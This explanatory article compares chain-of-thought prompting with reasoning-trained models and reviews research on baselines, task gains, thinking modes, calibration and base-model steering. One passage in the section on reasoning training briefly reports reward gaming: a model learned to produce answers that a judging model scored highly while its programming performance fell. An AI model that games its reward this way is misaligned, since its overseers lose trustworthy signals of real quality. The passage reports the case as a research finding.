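# Chain-of-thought prompting as a substitute for reasoning training: where it helps, where it fails and how far to trust it

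## Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers, in order to get better answers. Since 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which have been trained further so that they write out their reasoning by default. Prompting takes only a sentence or a few examples, while the training requires computing power, a supply of suitable problems and access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone choosing a model therefore has a practical reason to ask how far prompting can reproduce the benefits of that training.

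### Why written steps can change an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the user's question and its own output so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and if it gives its answer first, it has only the question to work from.

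*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to say how many apples the cafeteria has now without first writing out any reasoning, it answered 27. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Because it had already written the 3, it only had to add two one-digit numbers to get the final answer.

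A reasoning model gets the same question with no examples and no instruction. Its reply opens with working, set apart from the answer, that tends to be longer and less tidy than the prompted kind. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes text that restates the task, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. For the apples question, the model would probably write the same two sums, perhaps check the subtraction again, and then give the answer, 9. The extra text is mostly unnecessary on a problem this small, but it is useful on a hard proof, where the first approach is often wrong and the model needs room to try another.

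Written steps might help simply because longer output gives the model more computation, or because any text on the problem's topic brings relevant knowledge into play. Wei and colleagues tested both possibilities with two large Google models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answered. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as answering directly. For these models, then, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. These are average scores, so they don't show how far the written steps account for any particular answer.

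### Two ways of asking

Both standard forms of the prompt date from 2022. In January, Wei and colleagues placed a few worked examples (eight, for most of their arithmetic tests) before the new question. Each example consisted of a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and the model continued the pattern. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had trained models to produce written steps. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had also used intermediate computations called "scratchpads", both in training and in prompts. Wei and colleagues showed that a handful of examples in ordinary language was enough across a wide range of tasks, provided the model was large.

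In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced a version without examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, using the same words for every task. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Accuracy was higher with eight worked examples, at 48.7%, but someone has to write them, and Kojima and colleagues found that they help less when their type does not match the question.

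Their procedure, which called the model twice, also shows how the method works. The first call generated the reasoning. The second gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the next number the model produced was taken as its answer. The model therefore computed its answer from text that it had largely written itself.

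In both forms, the prompt changes only the context, which is the text the model computes from. The weights don't change, so a new conversation without the prompt starts from the old behaviour. Each prompted answer uses more tokens and takes longer.

### What reasoning training changes

Three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrate the terms used here. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a base model, trained only to predict text. DeepSeek-V3 is the instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which the company built from DeepSeek-V3-Base and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

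The simplest version of the recipe produced a forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for being correct, plus one for keeping reasoning and answer in their proper places. Nobody graded the steps. The algorithm then scored each solution against its siblings:

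advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, then, ignoring the formatting reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, while two further terms keep each update small and the model close to a recent copy of itself. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

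DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for length, and words of second thought such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The starting score deserves a closer look than it usually gets. The training template told the model from the outset to reason first and answer afterwards, so 15.6% is already, in effect, the score of a base model with a reasoning prompt. Base models are poor at following any instruction, however, and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 reached 39.2% on the same competition. The size of the gain from training depends heavily on which of these two serves as the starting point. (Whether the training creates ability or draws out what the base model already had is a separate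 dispute.)

The method depends on automatic checking, which limits where it works. A program can verify answers in mathematics and code, but not the quality of an essay. When DeepSeek used another model to judge general answers, the system learned over long training to produce answers that the judging model scored highly, while its performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used that kind of reward only in the last few hundred training steps.

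A model can also learn to reason by imitating another model's answers, which takes less computing. While training DeepSeek-R1 through several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 sample answers. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, selected because they led to correct answers. The company then trained six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reproduce the samples, which average more than 5,000 tokens each. Alibaba's Qwen team used a related method, training small models on the output probabilities of larger ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that these models performed better than small models put through the full four-stage training, and took a tenth of the computing time.

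*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the training took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes the base model, which cost far more. The sum is small for a company but large for a hospital department or a research group, and most users of commercial models cannot retrain them at all. Unlike a prompt, both kinds of training change the model's weights, so the model keeps reasoning this way in every later conversation. Training can also interfere with the older technique of putting worked examples in the prompt. Such examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse, and the company advises users to state the problem plainly instead.

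### Thinking modes

Some models have a thinking mode that determines whether they write their trained form of reasoning before replying or reply directly. The Qwen team built this into Qwen3 by taking a model already trained to reason and training it further on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking mode is off, the software inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model has learned to answer directly after an empty block.

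Because the switch leaves the weights the same, it gives a controlled comparison of performance with and without reasoning. Two separately trained models may differ in size, data, age and much else, and any of these could explain a difference in their scores. A developer may sell "reasoning" and "instruct" versions side by side without disclosing what else it changed, so such a pair does not prove that reasoning is the only difference. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) make this distinction between a switch and a vendor's pair.

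Even when the same model is tested with thinking on and off, the effect of reasoning varies widely with the task. On *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of AI agents with unequal information have to coordinate, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% without a cap. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised one accuracy score only from 0.985 to 0.992, and the researchers left it off for their main experiments because the gain was too small to justify the cost and delay.

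Comparing a model with thinking on and off measures only what the written reasoning adds when the model answers. It doesn't show how the model would perform without reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both settings. Results also depend on how thinking is turned off. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, several models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower when researchers left thinking on but cut the reasoning to nothing than when they used the official off setting. A model may also write out its working in the reply itself. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen4-Max did so for about three in four mathematics questions, even with its reasoning mode off and a request for the answer alone.

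### Why the request still matters

As of late 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and, as Ariel and colleagues note, no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models on which thinking cannot be disabled. Users of these models therefore cannot choose a step-by-step prompt instead of trained reasoning.

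Below the top tier, developers can still choose whether some models reason. Claude Haiku 5.5 reasons by default, but developers can turn thinking off at all but the two highest effort settings. OpenAI offers a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, its fast model, but not on the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Defaults vary among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On T-Systems' hosting service, reasoning is off by default for Mistral Small 4 and on by default for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and developers can change either setting. In *S1Arena-MM*, 8 of the 21 open models ran only with thinking off.

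People usually switch thinking off to save money and time. Anthropic bills thinking at the output rate, even when the customer never sees the text. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B needed an average of 744 tokens on GSM8K with thinking on to match the accuracy it reached with 153 tokens with thinking off. Since 153 tokens are enough for a few lines of working, the result seems to compare trained reasoning with ordinary written steps, not with an absence of reasoning. On easy problems, the ordinary steps were enough. When the whole output was limited to 256 tokens, accuracy was 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with it on, almost entirely because the limit cut the reasoning short before an answer appeared.

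Small reasoning models can also fail to stop reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never stopped on a fair number of prompts, so the tests needed a cap of 32,000 tokens. Someone running a small model on their own hardware may well prefer an instruction-tuned one with a good prompt, if it performs well enough.

### Accuracy, calibration and trust

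So far the measure has been accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Anyone who acts on an answer also needs some idea of when it is likely to be wrong.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the days given a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70%. Calibration is agreement between confidence and results, which is distinct from skill. A forecaster who quotes the yearly average every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. For a language model, confidence here means the probability it gives, along with its answer, that the answer is right. If only 60% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident.

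Trust calibration concerns the person who uses the forecast. A farmer who relies heavily on tomorrow's forecast and only lightly on the one for ten days ahead has matched trust to reliability. A farmer who relies equally on both to plan the harvest trusts the later forecast too much relative to the earlier one, and may lose crops even if the forecaster stated every probability honestly.

Comparing prompted with trained reasoning involves asking whether the model is more accurate, whether its stated confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong, and whether a person can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading its output. A gain in accuracy does not guarantee a gain in the other two. For example, longer reasoning could raise accuracy by ten points and stated confidence by twenty, leaving the model more overconfident even though it is right more often. It could also persuade readers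 equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

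## Measuring what a step-by-step prompt adds

To measure what a step-by-step prompt adds, an evaluator runs the model on a fixed set of questions with known answers, once with the prompt and once without it, and scores both runs by the same rule. The gain is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. The model version, sampling settings and output length limit have to stay the same, or they could account for the difference.

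Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without the prompt and 136 with it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Because both runs use the same questions, the evaluator can also count the answers that changed. If 30 went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 14 points. The prompt probably helps, but 200 questions are too few to tell whether it helps a lot or hardly at all.

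The evaluator repeats the comparison, ideally with several templates (versions of the prompt that differ in wording and format). Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and small changes in layout also shift scores. The scoring rule needs checking too, because it can change the measured gain. When Ariel and colleagues asked one large Qwen model for the answer alone on GSM8K, it usually left out the box that the prompt required around the answer. Step-by-step prompting appeared to add 85.4 points when the scoring rule accepted only boxed answers, but it added 56.8 when the rule accepted correct answers in any format.

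The wording of the reasoning prompt seems to matter much less. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared several prompts on multiple-choice questions. Five led the model to reason before answering, and they ranged from a single clause giving it a role to a scaffold that had it write three worked examples first. Each added between 3.9 and 4.7 points, and the differences were too small to show that any one prompt was better. A much longer prompt that did not ask for reasoning added nothing.

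### What counts as a direct answer

The baseline, which is the run without the step-by-step prompt, is harder to get right because many models write out their working even when told to give only the answer. The baseline then already includes part of the effect being measured, so the measured gain is too small. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this.

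Researchers ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters under three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt told the model to think step by step. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

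The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished analysing the others. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers ran every condition with 24 templates and averaged each model's gain over them. They then repeated the experiment on six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's commercial Qwen4-Max.

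Models often wrote more than a bare answer when asked for one. On each mathematics benchmark, an average of 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, compared with 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from none to all depending on the model. One model, asked for only the result of a division, wrote 84 tokens, beginning with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. About two thirds of the long mathematics answers contained a genuine reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%, so the supposedly direct answers performed much more like reasoned ones.

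With Qwen4-Max's reasoning mode off, step-by-step prompting added 2.7 points on MATH-500 against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. The smaller figure understates how much the model relies on written reasoning, because 79% of its answers under the requested baseline were long, and every long answer from this model in the sample the researchers checked contained reasoning.

Since models differ in how often they do this, the baseline also affects which of them seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five on all four benchmarks. Of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 still changed order, so near-ties do not explain the reversals. The requested baseline was also sensitive to wording. Rewording the request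 for a bare answer reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K, whereas rewording "Let's think step by step" reversed fewer than 2%.

How often a direct answer includes reasoning depends on the format of the question. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with thinking off or at its lowest setting. A visible reasoning step appeared in 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of those to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of those to open-ended mathematics problems. When the models were told to answer without any reasoning, the figure for mathematics fell only to 62%, and accuracy on those problems fell by about 15 points in the models whose thinking can be switched off completely.

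The format of a question matters as well as its subject. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them so that Qwen3-32B only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer. The share of replies with a reasoning step fell from 87% to 37%, while accuracy hardly changed. A requested baseline is therefore least reliable on open-ended mathematics, the kind of task most often used to demonstrate the benefits of step-by-step prompting.

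### Correcting the gain and choosing a baseline

Ariel and colleagues offer a simple correction. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, *F* its accuracy when forced and *R* its accuracy when asked for a bare answer, and let *w* be the share of requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

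R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and therefore

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline should equal the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured gain of 2.7. Estimating *w*, the share of long answers, requires no answer key, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on mathematics. Across the 29 models, the correction reduced the number of pairs of models ranked in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

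The correction failed on HotpotQA. Many answers there are long names, which can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only about a fifth of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points on this benchmark, so slight differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models. The correction is useful only where long answers usually contain reasoning.

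The right baseline depends on how the model will be used. If a company plans to ask for short answers but will accept whatever the model writes, the requested baseline shows what the step-by-step prompt would add. If the company's software accepts only a label or a number, the forced baseline is closer to the real alternative, but it requires an interface that lets the evaluator begin the model's reply.

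The forced baseline does not isolate the effect of reasoning perfectly either, because starting a model's reply for it can change its behaviour in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for a bare answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked and 50.7% when forced. Some of the difference between the two baselines can therefore come from something other than reasoning.

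Using the wrong baseline can lead a team to choose the wrong models for chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues considered a hypothetical team that can use it on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team ranked them by forced-baseline gains but ran the rest with a request for a bare answer, it lost an extra 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500. The opposite mistake lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that does not yet know how it will run the remaining models can test half its trial questions under each baseline. On GSM8K, this reduced the worst-case loss from 2.78 points to 1.83 without any extra calls to the models.

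### Average accuracy and repeated runs

A higher average can conceal a loss of reliability. In this invented example, a model answers each of ten questions ten times:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy questions | right 10 times out of 10 | right 10 times out of 10 |
| Three other easy questions | right 10 times out of 10 | right 9 times out of 10 |
| Four hard questions | never right | right 5 times out of 10 |
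| Average accuracy | 60% | 77% |
| Questions right every time | 6 | 3 |

With the prompt, the model gets questions it always failed right about half the time, but it occasionally misses questions it always got right. Someone who wants ideas on hard problems would probably accept those errors, but the prompt would make the model worse for someone who uses it only for the six easy questions.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt.

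Five of these models had no reasoning training. Telling them to "Think step by step" instead of answering directly raised each model's average accuracy. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share of questions answered correctly all 25 times rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

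Requiring 25 correct answers out of 25 is a severe test. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time has only a 47% chance of passing (0.97^25). A drop on this measure can therefore reflect rare errors that most users would never see. The measure matters most where a single wrong answer has serious consequences or where the same question comes up repeatedly.

Meincke and colleagues also sent the questions with no instruction about how to answer, and the models usually wrote a little reasoning anyway. People who normally type a bare question already get some of the benefit, so they should expect less than the full gain from adding "think step by step". Telling a model to reply with the answer alone may lower its accuracy.

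The prompt helped the three reasoning models little, if at all. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions Gemini answered correctly on every attempt also fell, by 13.1 points. The reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer to reply, which added 10 to 20 seconds, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the other models. All eight models are now old, and results from a single science benchmark may not hold for other tasks.

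Models still answer inconsistently, however. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, scores models on accuracy and consistency over repeated runs, and consistency was on average 10.3 points lower than accuracy. A buyer who compared only average accuracy would choose Claude Haiku 4.5 over GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%), even though it was less consistent (58.0% against 63.0%).

### Which tasks gain

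Early successes with chain-of-thought prompting came largely from mathematics. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it also helps with other tasks, using 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with the prompt and 56.1% without it.

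Their own tests, of 14 models on 20 datasets, showed a similar pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no improvement on questions about everyday situations, language understanding and reading. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. This is good evidence of where the prompt helps, but it is less useful for deciding when to use it, because sometimes the equals sign appears only after the model has started calculating.

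Sprague and colleagues investigated why mathematics benefits by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. For word problems, the model wrote its plan as a short Python program. The researchers then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model stated it immediately, the model worked through the program in text, or a computer ran the program. Most of the improvement came from working through the plan step by step rather than from having one, especially on mathematics. Running the program usually did better still. Written steps seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which ordinary software does more reliably. Where a model can run code, an evaluator should include that option in the comparison.

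In these baselines, models were asked to answer directly but could still write out their working. That could have distorted the difference in gains between algorithmic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues measured this difference again on BIG-Bench Hard. Algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the baseline asked for direct answers, and 18.2 points more when it forced them. The older comparisons had probably understated the difference.

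Step-by-step prompting still makes a large difference to small instruction-tuned models on suitable tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that it raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then adjusted each model's internal state once, just before it gave a direct answer, and reached 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen with about a tenth of the tokens. This method can't be used on a new problem, because they built each adjustment from earlier attempts at the same question, sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. Still, the result suggests that these models can produce many of the answers without a long written chain.

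More recent work on common sense mostly compares models with thinking on and off, so it measures trained reasoning rather than the effect of a prompt. The benefit still depends on the structure of the task in a similar way. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) broke compound questions into the single facts they depended on. Thinking made little difference to how well Qwen3 models recalled the single facts, but it clearly improved their answers to the compound questions. In *BrainBench*, thinking raised overall accuracy by only 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about what people mean or intend, and lost accuracy in several other categories.

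Tasks that don't look mathematical can also benefit from step-by-step reasoning. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to find the record at a given position in a long text or count the records of a certain type. Turning thinking on raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 13.0% to 97.7% at finding records and from 32.3% to 96.0% at counting them. A Gemma model improved from 26.3% to 78.0% at finding and from 30.3% to 61.7% at counting. The two modes also had different instructions and output limits, so thinking may not account for the whole difference. Still, both tasks involve keeping a running count, which is much easier to do in writing than in a single step.

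Difficulty alone is a poor guide to how much reasoning will improve accuracy. Wani and colleagues at Lenovo divided the accuracy points gained from a reasoning mode or model by the factor by which output tokens increased, so five extra points for five times as many tokens score 1. Competition mathematics and programming averaged above 1, while GPQA Diamond and a harder version of MMLU scored low although their questions are difficult. If a model does not know a fact, more reasoning is unlikely to supply it. Reasoning also adds little where accuracy is already close to 100%, as *SyntaxBench* (2026) found for simple operations on the letters of a word. On a few kinds of task, written reasoning lowers accuracy.

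### Small models that write code

The effect of step-by-step prompts on programming varies greatly between models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that chain-of-thought prompts made GPT-4o slightly better or slightly worse at writing short functions. Qwen models continued to benefit substantially from explicit prompting, though for Qwen2.5 the largest gains came from worked examples and contrasting explanations.

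Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen2.5-Coder models. They placed a short comment such as "Think step by step" before each of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, ran the resulting code, and counted how many programs passed the tests:

| Model | Direct | With the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
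| Base, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Base, 7 billion | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 |
| Base, 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |

The prompt helped every base model, but it made the smallest instruction-tuned model significantly worse. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, its effect on the instruction-tuned versions was too small to distinguish from chance. A large gain from the prompt is not a reason to choose a model, because even with the prompt, the best base model performed worse than the smallest instruction-tuned model without it.

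Part of the loss came from the test's 512-token output limit. With the prompt, the smallest instruction-tuned model wrote 339 tokens on average instead of 227, and the share of replies cut off by the limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those incomplete programs passed. The pass rate also fell among the replies that finished, from 66.7% to 52.3%, so a higher limit would have recovered only part of the loss. The result does not extend to all small models, since the prompt had no significant effect on either version of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder.

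These results also complicate the early claim by Wei and colleagues that chain-of-thought prompting harms small models. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of models, each released in several sizes. On any given benchmark, the prompting reduced the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the prompting will do harm, and anyone using a small model has to test that model on the intended task, with a realistic output limit.

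### Using confidence to decide when to reason

Only some questions benefit from reasoning, so a system could skip it when the model appears confident. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested this on seven datasets with two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They use "chain-of-thought" to mean the models' built-in thinking mode, not a step-by-step prompt.

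The system first obtains a direct answer and a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, it runs the question again with thinking on. The researchers compared four scores:

- the probability that the model states in words;
- the average probability of the tokens in its answer;
- the gap in probability between its two most likely tokens;
- the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

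They used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that needed the least compute while keeping accuracy within one point of what always reasoning achieved. They then applied that threshold to the rest.

With the best score for each model, the token savings were modest. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned on 68% of questions and scored 79.1%, against 79.9% when it always reasoned. It saved only about 13% of the tokens, presumably because it would have reasoned only briefly on the other 32%. Qwen3-32B saved about 19% and Qwen3-8B about 7%. No score worked well for all three models. The probability stated in words was almost useless, since its thresholds sent at least 98.9% of questions to the thinking mode.

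A perfect selector would do far better. If GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned only on the questions it got wrong when answering directly, it would have scored 85.0% while reasoning on fewer than half of all questions. That is higher than its score when it always reasoned, because reasoning sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In practice, the most common outcome for both Qwen3 models was reasoning on questions they had answered correctly without it.

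The token savings depended on the type of task. On general-knowledge questions, StrategyQA's yes/no questions, and a set of short mysteries and puzzles, the two larger models could match the accuracy of reasoning on every question with 30 to 50% fewer tokens. There was very little to save on GSM8K, because most direct answers were wrong.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The model's GSM8K score fell from 85.7% to 72.7% when it never reasoned before answering. Using a measure of confidence to decide whether it should reason first kept the score at 85.0% but saved only 7.5% of the tokens. On the 2025 AIME, the same method saved 36% of the tokens and accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, but the exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is two more correct answers.

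## Choosing between a prompt and a reasoning-trained model

A step-by-step prompt that adds 10 points of accuracy is a bargain if reasoning training would have added 12, and a poor substitute if it would have added 40. The recovered share puts the two gains on one scale:

recovered share = (assisted score − untrained score) / (trained score − untrained score)

The untrained score is a model's accuracy before reasoning training, and the trained score is its accuracy afterwards. The assisted score is the untrained model's accuracy with help, such as a prompt. If a model scores 40% untrained, 80% trained and 60% with a prompt, the prompt recovers (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or half of the gain from training.

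The share of the training gain that a prompt recovers does not indicate how many points remain. Recovering half leaves a gap of 20 points if the gain was 40, but only 2 if it was 4. When the gain is that small, ordinary sampling error can also move the share to almost any value. The share exceeds 100% if the prompt works better than the training and is negative if the prompt lowers the score.

The share also depends on the baseline. If the untrained model's prompt already includes "reason step by step", the share leaves out whatever that request contributed. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues compared eight models that have a thinking mode. Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from thinking in 11 of the 28 pairs.

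### Evidence that the ability is already there

Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model itself writes, so it may mostly make existing abilities appear more often. If so, a small intervention should make a model without this training perform much like a trained one.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered a base model by changing its internal activity. They used a small neural network to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result, based on that model's internal activity as it wrote them. For each category, they then found a vector, a list of numbers that moves the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

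Both models process the same text while answering a question. If they agree on the next token, the software writes it. If they disagree, the base model still produces the token, but the software first steers it by adding a vector to its internal activity. The software uses the vector that matches the category determined by the reasoning model's internal activity.

In four pairs, the reasoning model was trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. Steering only about 5 to 12% of the tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain from that training across GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 competition problems. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, steering raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, 14 points below the reasoning model. When the researchers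 used random vectors instead in two of the pairs, accuracy fell below that of the unassisted base model, so the vectors' directions mattered.

Steering did much less for reasoning models trained by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It recovered almost none of the gain from reasoning training for the two smallest and 12 to 32% of it, depending on the test, for the two largest. The paper's 11% average for imitation seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. Without that model, the average is about 8%. At 32 billion parameters, both kinds of reasoning model came from the same base model and scored within two points of each other, so the size of the gain does not explain why steering recovered less of it for imitation.

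Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already take, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture imitation-trained reasoning badly. They also tested only mathematics and capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long attempts that hard problems need.

Two tokens can be enough to bring a base model's maths accuracy about level with that of its reasoning-trained version. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues wrote the opening of a base model's reply and let the model continue. Starting the replies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by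 reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's replies with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%, level with its trained version.

Results on harder problems were more mixed. On AIME 2024, the opening raised Olmo's score from 12.0% to 23.3%, about half of the gain from training, which brought it to 35.2%. Qwen3-14B rose from 10.1% to 30.0% with the opening, above the 26.6% of its trained version. But that version had learned only from the training problems of the MATH benchmark, so the comparison is with a fairly light course of reinforcement learning. The finished Qwen3-14B that Alibaba released scored 96.8% on MATH-500 with thinking on, ten points above the base model with the opening.

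The extra length of the replies does not explain the effect, because some openings led Olmo to write twice as much as "Okay" did and still lowered its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of these words to the training data. Olmo's developers had included synthetic reasoning traces late in its original training, and 83% of them began with "Okay". When the researchers repeated that stage with every "okay" changed to "chicken", accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. In another run, they changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose", and the prompt "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step" (17% and 15%). "Think step by step" seems to work partly because similar words appeared next to reasoning in the training data.

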